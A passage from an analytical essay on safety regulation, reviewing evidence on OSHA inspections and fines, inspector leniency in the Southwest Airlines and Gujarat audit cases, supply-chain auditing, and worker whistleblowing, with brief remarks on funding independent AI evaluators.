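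A year later, independent teams would make unannounced visits to a random sample of plants from every group, including plants that had disclosed nothing, to estimate what share of hazards each group had disclosed. To find out whether managers had known about the undisclosed hazards, the teams could compare their findings with maintenance logs and production records, like the ones that exposed Upper Big Branch, and interview workers in private. If a hazard appears in the plant's own records but not in its disclosures, somebody kept quiet about it, whereas a hazard missing from both may have been missed because nobody looked for it.

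If Pfaff and Sanchirico are right, the waiver alone should do little, and plants with both the waiver and the threat should disclose the largest share of their hazards. The threat alone could even lead plants to test less, to avoid creating records. If Bardach and Kagan are right about resentment, adding the threat should make plants disclose a smaller share, even when promised a waiver.

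## Do tougher inspections make workplaces safer?

If fear of penalties leads people to hide hazards, and hidden hazards hurt workers, tough inspections should do little for safety and might even reduce it. Researchers can test this with injury records, which reflect an inspection's overall effect on safety, including any harm caused by managers withholding information. Most of the evidence comes from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator.

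National injury rates are little help in judging whether tougher inspections make workplaces safer. Morrison (2011), in *Keeping workers safe*, notes that rates fell under George W. Bush, when OSHA expanded its advice to employers, and again under Barack Obama, when it hired more inspectors and raised penalties. Supporters of either approach could claim the credit, but rates had been falling for most of the time since the government began measuring them.

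### Why inspected plants differ from the rest

OSHA tends to send inspectors where a worker has complained, someone has been badly hurt or the injury rate is high. Inspected plants therefore have more injuries than uninspected ones, even if the inspections help.

Following the same plants over time can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 identical plants average ten injuries a year, with luck pushing each year's total up or down, and an inspector visits the plants that had fifteen last year. Even if the visits change nothing, those plants will average about ten the next year, and the inspector will seem to have cut injuries by a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The evidence is in*, a trade-press article, reports that workers' compensation claims in Washington state fell by about 25% at businesses that inspectors had cited for violations, compared with 5%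 at businesses that had seen no enforcement. Regression to the mean could account for part of that difference.

Choosing plants at random avoids both problems, because the luck and the hazards should then be about the same in each group.

### Inspections by lottery

A 1993 mandate required California's safety agency to inspect some workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 others between 1996 and 2006. They didn't know exactly which workplaces had been eligible for selection, so they matched each inspected workplace with another in the same industry and region. Every workplace in the comparison group had at least ten employees, belonged to a single-site firm, and had gone two years without an inspection.

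Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. The benefits lasted at least four years, according to ISHN's *Study* (2012), a trade-magazine report.

The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The study lacked the full list of workplaces in the draw, so its comparison group might have included some that inspectors had picked but never visited. But injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, so the matching seems to have worked well.

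OSHA also used a lottery in Site-Specific Targeting, the programme that sent federal inspectors to the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. The programme often listed more workplaces than a local office could visit, so software drew names at random. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces listed from 2001 to 2010. Those drawn for inspection had 3% fewer injuries involving days away from work than those not drawn, in the year of the draw and the three years after it. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

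Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, published a larger figure from the same programme. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the gap arises because the 3% figure compares workplaces that the software drew with those it didn't, whether or not an inspector turned up. In the paper's appendix, Johnson and colleagues show that by the end of the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the first group and 28% of the second. The draw therefore raised the chance of a visit by only 50 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of what a visit itself achieved:

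effect of a visit ≈ 3% ÷ 0.5 = 6%

The rest of the gap must come from differences in the samples, periods and methods. The 3% figure deserves at least as much weight as the 9%, because it comes from the analysis the researchers committed to in advance.

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme differently, using the jump in inspections at the injury rate that put a workplace on OSHA's list. In the 2019 version, they too report that inspections reduced cases involving days away from work.

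These studies show that a visit from an inspector probably prevents some injuries, but a visit can involve both cooperation and penalties. An inspector under the federal programme arrived unannounced, told managers that their injury rate was high, walked through the site, and then discussed the strengths and weaknesses of their safety arrangements. If she had found violations, OSHA typically imposed a fine a few weeks later, and often reduced it if the employer fixed the fault immediately. The drop in injuries could be due to her advice, the fine or both.

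### What the fine adds

In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, Wayne Gray and John Scholz followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty, but inspections without penalties appeared to have no effect.

In *Can government facilitate cooperation?*, Scholz and Gray (1997) then used the same plants to test two explanations. If inspections work by deterrence, only those that impose penalties should reduce injuries. But inspections might also help managers and workers cooperate by giving them information they can both rely on. When a worker complains to OSHA and an inspector comes, managers learn that their staff don't trust them to deal with a hazard. On this theory, inspections that follow complaints should reduce injuries even without a fine.

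The results partly supported both explanations. Inspections that workers had asked for reduced injuries whether or not they led to a penalty, while regular inspections reduced injuries only when they led to one. Scholz and Gray concluded that information mattered more than coercion in complaint inspections. This is encouraging for anyone who wants workers to speak up. It doesn't show that inspectors should be friendly with managers, since a stern inspector can pass on a complaint just as well and the cooperation in their theory is between managers and workers.

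Comparing inspections with and without penalties is flawed because many of the regular inspections without penalties were hardly inspections at all. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, explain that from 1981 to 1986, inspectors on regular visits began by checking the plant's injury records. If its injury rate was below the manufacturing average, they left without looking at the machinery or issuing a penalty. Complaint inspections were exempt from this procedure, so they may have worked without penalties simply because an inspector went to look at the hazard.

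The effect of a penalty is also hard to separate from the effect of fixing the hazards the inspector found. In the same data, inspections that imposed a penalty overlapped almost completely with those that found a serious violation, so the 22% includes the benefit of fixing those violations.

Gray and Mendeloff repeated the analysis with later data. The table shows their estimates of the average yearly reduction in injuries from an inspection, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Their method is simpler than the one used for the 22% figure and produces smaller estimates.

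| Inspection | 1979–85 | 1987–91 | 1992–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, with penalty | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Regular, with or without penalty | 1.6% | 1.0% | −0.4% |
| After a complaint, with penalty | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| After a complaint, with or without penalty | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

By the 1990s, none of these effects was distinguishable from zero. Gray and Mendeloff found only partial explanations. Many of OSHA's standards dated from the 1960s or earlier and may no longer have covered the main causes of injury. Rising workers' compensation costs may have given employers a reason to prevent injuries before any inspector came. From the mid-1990s, OSHA also told inspectors to focus less on the number of violations they cited and more on solving problems. The estimated effects were lower after this change than before, although supporters of cooperation would expect it to make each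 visit more effective. But the decline had begun years earlier, so the change can't have caused all of it.

### Strained backs and caught fingers

In the 1990s data, inspections with penalties still seemed to reduce injuries at smaller plants. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, asked which injuries had fallen at plants with fewer than 250 workers. If managers only correct the violations that inspectors cite, only injuries related to those violations should fall. If an inspection instead makes managers take safety more seriously in general, injuries that no rule covers should fall too.

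OSHA has detailed rules about machine guards and none about lifting. Yet inspections that led to penalties had no detectable effect on injuries in which workers got caught in equipment, while exertion injuries, such as strained backs, fell by about 10% over four years. Citations for missing protective equipment did have the expected effect, with eye abrasions falling by about 24% over four years at the cited plants. Mendeloff and Gray concluded that inspections often work by getting managers to pay attention to safety. If so, a fine's benefit may depend less on its size than on whether it alarms someone in charge.

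Penalties may instead have encouraged employers to move injured workers to lighter duties. Mendeloff and Gray's data covered only injuries that kept people away from work. If a warehouse worker strains his back, his employer can give him a desk job for a week and record "restricted work" instead of days away. This is harder with a crushed hand. Between 1992 and 1998, manufacturers' recorded exertion injuries with days away from work fell by 34%, while crushing injuries rose by 3%. If penalties led to more of these moves, the figures would show much the same pattern even if just as many workers hurt their backs. They acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

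### A fine in the local paper

Fines can also affect plants that no inspector has visited. In April 2009, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. OSHA issued a press release, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day. The following month, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever penalties passed $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others.

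Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. A plant with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, except that OSHA announces only the larger fine. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. By comparison, earlier research found that inspecting a workplace reduces violations at its later inspections by 28% to 48%. In this draft of the paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to match the effect of one press release.

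Inspectors found fewer violations, and inspections triggered by deaths or other very serious accidents also became less common. Alarmed managers might have learned to hide violations, but they can't easily hide accidents that serious. Johnson's evidence for penalties is therefore more convincing than a drop in recorded sprains would be.

The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson suggests that workers there can use the news to demand safer conditions, so employers improve safety before their own violations reach the papers. Workers who read about a neighbouring plant may also become more willing to complain. If he is right, a fine does more for safety when workers know about it and have enough power to press for changes.

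A research review described in ISHN's *Study* (2015) found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited or mixed evidence that the threat of inspection does. Johnson's results suggest that one reason is that most managers never hear about fines at other firms unless somebody publicises them.

### Polite inspectors and trusted firms

None of these studies measured the inspector's manner. Peter May, who had helped devise the scheme that separates formality from willingness to threaten, later examined its effects with Robert Wood in a study of American building inspectors and homebuilders. They found that an inspector's style had no direct effect on how well builders complied with the building code, but it did have an indirect effect, through what builders knew about the code and how willing they were to cooperate. A homebuilder generally needs the inspector's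 approval to finish a house, so the pressure to comply is strong however the inspector behaves. Style could matter more in a factory that sees an inspector once a decade.

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs take partnership much further by exempting workplaces with low injury rates and good safety systems from routine inspections, although the agency still responds to complaints and serious accidents. Members' low injury rates can't show that the scheme works, because a workplace needs a low rate to join.

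Morrison reports criticism that OSHA relaxed its standards and admitted some companies whose safety records should have kept them out. John Henshaw, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2004, told Morrison that he had used membership as one measure of OSHA's effectiveness. Measuring success this way gives an agency a reason to admit and keep doubtful members. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some sites had stayed in the scheme after deaths linked to serious safety failings, and that OSHA had not properly evaluated whether the scheme worked.

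### Injuries that nobody records

Employers record most of the injuries counted in these studies, and some have a reason to underreport. A drop in recorded injuries may mean only that a smaller share is being recorded. The same is true of a drop in hazard reports.

Suppose a plant has 50 injuries a year and records 40 of them, or 80%. After an inspection it records 36, a fall of 10%. Actual injuries may have fallen to 45 with the plant still recording 80% of them, or there may still have been 50 with the plant recording only 72%. An inspection can also make a plant keep better records. If actual injuries fell to 45 but the plant now recorded 90% of them, its count would rise slightly even though it had become safer.

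In the 1980s, inspectors gave plants a reason to under-record injuries, because a plant with a low injury rate could avoid a full inspection. The Cato Institute (1991), a libertarian think tank, reported that OSHA had dropped the records check partly because it feared that firms were hiding injuries. Gray and Mendeloff cite research by Ruser and Smith, who found signs of under-recording, but only at plants that had not been inspected. That would make uninspected plants look safer than they were and cause the early studies to underestimate the effect of inspections.

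Site-Specific Targeting created a similar incentive, because a workplace that reported few injuries stayed off the inspection list. Johnson and colleagues discuss the evidence in their appendix. OSHA's audits found little misreporting, and a comparison with compensation claims in Minnesota found no systematic under-reporting to the survey that OSHA used. But audits that check the survey against the employer's own log can't detect an injury that was never logged. Research on similar surveys shows that young workers and those with minor injuries are less likely to tell their employers, and that small employers are less likely to report the injuries they are told about.

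If inspections don't change the share of injuries that employers record, gaps in the records make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. Johnson and colleagues can't observe whether that share changed. They focused on serious injuries, which employers record more reliably, and ran a separate check that excluded every workplace OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping. A workplace that hid its injuries and was never cited for it would still be in the sample.

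The California study is less vulnerable to underreporting because Levine and colleagues counted workers' compensation claims instead of entries in OSHA logs. Injured workers have a financial incentive to file claims. Employers can still discourage claims, especially small ones, but costs fell for claims both above and below $2,000. This is therefore the best evidence that inspections prevent actual injuries, though it can't show whether they would prevent more with larger fines or with none.

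### Varying only the penalty

In July 2025 OSHA extended a 70% discount on fines from employers with up to 10 workers to those with up to 25. It also introduced a 15% reduction for employers who correct a hazard immediately. The federal lottery is little help in predicting the effect, because until 2009 OSHA drew its lists from a survey of workplaces with at least 40 employees. In earlier work, Mendeloff and Gray found that penalty inspections in the 1990s helped most at workplaces with fewer than a hundred workers, particularly those without unions. If the fines were the reason, OSHA is reducing them at the kind of workplace where they help most.

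OSHA could test this by randomising which employers get their fines waived. Inspectors would inspect, cite violations and set repair deadlines in the same way at every workplace in the trial. A computer would then randomly assign each employer either to pay the full fine or to have it waived on proof of repair. Nobody would have to leave a known hazard in place. Researchers would compare compensation claims and hospital records over the next four years, and a different inspector, who didn't know which employers had paid, would make an unannounced visit and interview workers in private.

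If penalties reduce injuries by themselves, claims should fall further at workplaces that paid penalties than at those that didn't. If an inspector's attention is enough to reduce injuries, the two groups should improve about equally. If fines make managers secretive in ways that affect safety, the workplaces that paid should disclose a smaller share of their hazards and have more injuries than the others.

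## Do close relations make inspectors lenient?

Even if a close relationship with a firm brings an inspector more information, it won't make anyone safer if she stops acting on what she learns.

An inspector can be close to a firm in three ways. The firm may pay her, as Boeing pays the engineers who check parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. It may control something she hopes to get later, such as another contract, a job or permission to return. For example, METR, which tests AI models, needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Or she may know the managers well and find it awkward to report their violations. These causes of leniency need different remedies, because rotating auditors between firms doesn't change who pays them, and a government salary doesn't stop an inspector from becoming friendly with managers.

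### Southwest's overdue inspections

The FAA pays its own inspectors, so the Southwest Airlines case shows what can go wrong even when the firm doesn't pay them. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights.

On 15 March 2007 Southwest told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline that it had missed some of these checks. The lapse affected 46 aircraft. FAA rules required the airline to ground them and the inspector to make sure it did. According to *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, the maintenance inspector instead encouraged Southwest to formally report the lapse under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty.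 The FAA accepted that report on 19 March.

In the eight days after it first told the inspector, Southwest flew the overdue aircraft 1,451 times, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. Yet when it filed the formal report, Southwest had said it was complying with the order, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. Two other FAA inspectors and officials at Southwest reported that the principal inspector had knowingly let the flights continue.

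One of those two inspectors had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with safety orders as early as 2003. In 2006 he began urging the FAA to review the airline's whole system for complying with them, which the agency had last reviewed in 1999. The FAA didn't start the review until details of the 2007 disclosure became public. By the time of the disclosure, FAA inspectors had also left 21 key inspections of the airline undone for at least five years.

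After one of the two voiced his concerns, someone complained about him anonymously. The FAA office manager said the principal inspector had indicated that the complaint came from a Southwest representative. It was vague and never substantiated, but the FAA took the whistleblower off oversight work for five months while it investigated. The agency only transferred the principal inspector to another office.

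### How disclosure became a shield

The disclosure programme worked in one respect, because Southwest reported the violation a day after it said it had found it. But the airline was supposed to earn its immunity by fixing the underlying problem. Southwest violated four safety orders eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted its disclosures without making sure it had a lasting solution. Southwest could therefore report a violation and continue it, and Kaplow and Shavell had warned against letting firms report violations with so little consequence.

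The programme also let a single inspector accept a disclosure and close the case. A good relationship with the airline had brought the violation to the inspector's attention, but his office manager didn't realise how serious it was, because nobody had to show it to him.

The principal inspector knew his counterpart at Southwest well. This manager, who ran the airline's disclosures and its compliance with safety orders, had reported to him as an FAA inspector and joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving the agency. His move also showed the remaining inspectors that Southwest might hire them. There is no evidence that the principal inspector wanted such a job, and the DOT Office of Inspector General didn't separate the effect of friendship from that of career prospects. The principal inspector's superiors may have encouraged leniency too. In 2003 the FAA had launched a customer service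 initiative that treated airlines and other aviation businesses, rather than passengers, as its customers.

The watchdog's account has outside support. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reports that separate inquiries by the inspector general, the US Office of Special Counsel and a House committee all found alarming evidence that people in these joint programmes often lacked the integrity the programmes depended on.

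Later events suggest that friendship was only part of the problem. AVweb's trade-press article *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the Transportation Department upheld complaints that FAA inspectors found dealing with Southwest intimidating and that the agency's leaders had interfered in the office between 2018 and 2020. An internal FAA investigation found mismanagement there "despite changes to management and staffing throughout the years". Inspectors who feel intimidated by an airline are not close to it, and replacing them won't help if their successors face the same pressure from the agency's leaders.

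### Auditors in Gujarat

Southwest is a single case, and nobody can know what a more distant inspector would have done there, but researchers ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

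The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

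Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, covering 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small profit.
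3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

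Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Back-check readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

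The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the old reports, auditors put 73% of airborne particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, whereas the back-checks found only 19% there. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms, too, reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

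About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued closure warnings or ordered utilities cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

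The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant.

### Why no single reform gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, suppose an auditor who invents a passing report saves $2,000 in laboratory costs and keeps a client worth $9,000 in future profits. If the regulator catches him, he loses a licence worth $40,000. His chance of being caught is 2% without back-checks and 20% with them.

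| Reform | Gain from inventing the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11,000 | $800 |
| Random assignment only | $2,000 | $800 |
| Back-checks only | $11,000 | $8,000 |
| Both | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The inspector will fabricate his report unless both reforms are in place, so a researcher who tried either one alone would conclude that it was useless. With both in place, the plant would have to bribe him with more than $6,000 to get a false report.

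Some evidence on individual parts of the new rules exists, but it doesn't come from random assignment. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, auditors suddenly reported more pollution at plants under the new rules but not at other plants. There was also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made audit firms more accurate at the plants they audited under the old rules.

The experiment can't fully separate the causes of leniency either. Assigning auditors at random stopped plants from rehiring a lenient one, but it also broke up existing relationships. Auditors could have falsified reports to keep a client or out of loyalty to people they knew. Under the old system, many auditors charged less than the measurements cost, which suggests that money was the main reason, since loyalty wouldn't explain such low prices.

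### Returning auditors and paying suppliers

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) looks at payment and familiarity separately. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company carried out all the audits, checking whether suppliers followed their buyers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. The study compares audits of the same factory over time and allows for how many times the company had audited it before. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

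| Audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | almost 0.5 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

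Auditors reported about 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid them, and about 4% fewer when they had audited the same site before. Both differences support keeping auditors at a distance from the firms they inspect, but they are small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. The supply-chain auditors worked for a large company that other clients relied on, so they may have had more to lose from a bad audit.

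Unlike Duflo and colleagues, Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they couldn't tell how many violations each team had missed. The auditing company chose teams mainly by language and availability, and interviews suggested that a factory's record of violations didn't affect who paid. That makes it less likely that returning auditors or supplier-paid audits went to better factories.

They also could not tell why returning auditors recorded less. The auditors may have been lenient with managers they knew, or they may have checked the same things as last time and missed other problems. A new auditor could help in either case. But if a returning auditor only has blind spots, a better checklist might be enough, and the auditor wouldn't need to be less friendly.

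### What familiarity teaches

Makkai and Braithwaite also studied the revolving door in nursing home regulation, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. They distinguished between identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and lacking toughness, and found that these attitudes didn't reliably go together. They found only weak evidence that a background in the industry made inspectors more lenient. A former director of nursing may sympathise with a home that can't find night staff and still mark it down, and she may be better at spotting a doctored care record. But attitudes are a poor guide to missed violations, so some of these inspectors may still have overlooked them.

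Short and colleagues' results partly support the idea that experience teaches inspectors where to look. Teams with a longer-serving member recorded more violations, though each extra year of service added less. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn tricks of the trade, such as how to detect child labour when no children are in the building. Auditors can learn these tricks at any factory, but knowing a particular factory well didn't have the same benefit. Teams recorded fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before.

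Experienced inspectors may also leave out violations that don't matter. Bardach and Kagan observed that new inspectors tend to cite everything because they can't yet judge what is dangerous. This explains the supply-chain audits less well, because those auditors answered a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and had less room for judgement.

A cooperative approach may still help factories improve. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers' working conditions improved more when the monitoring scheme signalled such an approach and when auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true.

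### Safeguards both sides could accept

Someone other than the inspected firm can choose and pay the auditor. This keeps most of the benefits of cooperation, because auditors can listen and give advice no matter who pays them. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing in nine high-risk fields by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, suggests that auditors chosen by the audited firm have a reason to be lenient so that it will choose them again, while those appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work. The hope of future work can therefore encourage honesty if a public body does the hiring.

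In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the evaluators. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in a developer or later take a job there. The plan resembles the first two changes in Gujarat, but the experiment didn't test whether those would work without back-checks. To add back-checks to the plan, a second team could repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests.

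Both sides could also accept a second signature on disclosures. After the Southwest case, the FAA began requiring an office manager to approve each disclosure and a senior airline official to sign it. The FAA also agreed to a two-year ban on former inspectors representing an airline they had inspected. They could still work for the airline, so the industry could keep using their expertise. A cooperative regulator also needs to hear from its own inspectors. The DOT Office of Inspector General wanted an independent body to investigate inspectors' warnings, but the FAA offered a new internal reporting system, which the Office called unacceptable.

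Rotation is harder to agree on. The FAA objected that it would uproot inspectors' families, and estimated that moving principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year, or $129.3 million if it moved all flight inspectors. The watchdog suggested reassigning only those who had grown too close to an airline. Gujarat's three-year limit hadn't prevented widespread false reporting, so rotation seems a poor substitute for changing who hires the auditor. Pairing a returning inspector with a newcomer would cost less and preserve some of the relationship. But Short and colleagues counted a team as returning if any member had been there before, so their results don't show whether adding a newcomer would help.

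None of these studies measured whether independence changed how much people told auditors. The auditors in Gujarat took samples from chimneys and drains, which didn't require anyone's trust. An AI evaluator who needs staff to explain an internal system depends much more on their willingness to talk. Even if a common fund paid her, she might be lenient with a developer that could make her next visit difficult.

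## When workers tell inspectors what they know

If a technician reports a sticking pressure valve and somebody fixes it, everyone on her shift is safer, but only she risks her job.

### One worker's risk, everyone's benefit

Suppose a worker has 19 coworkers, and fixing a broken valve would be worth $500 to each of the 20 people because it would make them less likely to get hurt. She thinks a complaint has a 50% chance of getting the valve fixed and a 10% chance of getting her fired, which would cost her $20,000.

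| | Calculation | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Her own gain | 0.5 × $500 | $250 |
| Her colleagues' gain | 0.5 × 19 × $500 | $4,750 |
| Her own loss | 0.1 × $20,000 | $2,000 |

The shift as a whole would gain $3,000 from a complaint, but she would lose $1,750, so she has a reason to keep quiet. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) cites earlier work by Weil and Pyles, who argued that workers complain too little for this reason.

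Suppose a good law against retaliation cuts her chance of dismissal to 1%. Her expected loss falls to $200, and complaining becomes barely worthwhile. But if she thinks the inspector has only a 30% chance of getting the valve fixed, her expected gain is $150 and she keeps quiet again. Protection from retaliation doesn't help much if she doubts that complaining will get the valve fixed.

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, describe a survey of almost 4,000 employees. About half thought regulators lacked the interest or ability to act against companies. 59% expected their identity to come out even if they reported anonymously, and 28% had seen or experienced a case in which that had happened.

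The calculation leaves out conscience and rewards. Most of the tobacco informants talked out of conscience once investigators had promised confidentiality. A regulator could also pay the technician more than she stands to lose, but Collier reports in *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* that research suggests very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing, because employees stop receiving the information they would need to report a problem.

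### Manager, inspector or hotline

A technician who reports a faulty valve to a manager could get it fixed that afternoon. But the manager would know who had complained, and may be the person who postponed the repair.

An inspector walking round a plant can look at a valve herself and ask questions, and she has the power to make the company act. But everyone nearby can see which workers talk to her and for how long.

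If a technician calls the regulator from home about a problem with a valve, nobody at the plant sees her call. But if an inspector then goes straight to that valve, the manager may work out who called, especially if only two people knew about the problem. If she called anonymously, the inspector may also have no way to ask her which valve she meant.

A secret complaint may also fail to trigger an inspection. OSHA's federal programme received about 570,000 tips between January 2003 and June 2023. According to Heese and Leonelli, these triggered 22% of its inspections, but only 29% of the tips led to one. A worker whose tip didn't lead to an inspection might not bother to call again.

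### When a fine makes the news

Johnson had used OSHA's cutoff for press releases to show that publicised fines led nearby workplaces to break fewer rules. Heese and Leonelli used the same cutoff to test whether publicity made workers more willing to complain. They looked at 554 press releases about fines up to $30,000 above the cutoff. Their comparison group was counties in the same state where OSHA had inspected the same industry at about the same time and imposed a fine below the cutoff, without a press release. They then compared how the number of tips changed in the two groups over the next six months.

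Tips about the same industry rose by about 15% in the counties with a press release. The increase was small in absolute terms, about 400 extra tips across all 554 press releases, and it disappeared after about six months.

| Press release | Increase in tips |
|---|---|
| The inspection began with a worker's tip | 37% |
| The inspection began for another reason | 9% |
| It mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme | 19% |
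| It didn't mention the programme | None detectable |
| News outlets covered it | 20% |
| No news outlet covered it | None detectable |
| The state had an above-median share of union members | 20% |
| The state had a below-median share | None detectable |

The first two rows suggest that workers respond most when they learn that someone else's complaint led to a fine. But the tips didn't occur at random, and workers in those counties may already have been more willing to complain.

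Workers' willingness to speak may have risen by more than 15%. If publicity also made workplaces safer, as Johnson found, there were fewer hazards to report. For example, if hazards fell by 10% while tips rose by 15%, the share of hazards that workers reported would have risen by about 28% (1.15 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.28).

The extra tips were also useful. Inspections triggered by tips rose by 14%, and inspectors found 21% more violations during them. Reported injuries fell by 48% between seven and 24 months after a press release, but from a very low base, and the publicity itself may have led employers to improve safety.

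These results are good evidence that visible penalties encourage workers to complain, whereas the Gretley prosecutions made managers more guarded. They don't show that heavier fines would encourage workers more, because employers in both groups of counties had been fined. When Heese and Leonelli included larger fines, the effect weakened. They think this is because the largest fines punish unusual violations that workers elsewhere don't recognise from their own jobs.

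### Fear of another agency

In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an Air Force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a mandatory safety meeting, then arrested those who were in the country illegally. Grittner and Johnson found that complaints to OSHA afterward dropped substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but hardly changed at those with few.

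Grittner and Johnson tested this on a larger scale using Secure Communities, a programme that required local agencies to send the immigration service the fingerprints of people they arrested. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, and some industries employed many more Hispanic workers than others. This let them check whether complaints changed when a county joined, and whether they changed most where the workforce was most Hispanic. They used inspections triggered by complaints as a measure of complaints, and inspections triggered by serious injuries as a measure of injuries.

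Their 2020 draft estimates that the programme reduced complaints by at least 18% in an entirely Hispanic workforce compared with one that had no Hispanic workers. Injuries rose by 16% to 30% on the same comparison. Hazards reports that a 2021 version of the paper found a 50% drop in complaints. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both versions found fewer complaints and more injuries.

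Grittner and Johnson think employers spent less on safety once they realised their workers wouldn't complain. Inspectors found more violations at the affected workplaces, and the researchers found no sign that employers had replaced experienced Hispanic workers with newcomers, which might also have raised injuries. If they are right, the possibility of a complaint protects workers even when nobody complains.

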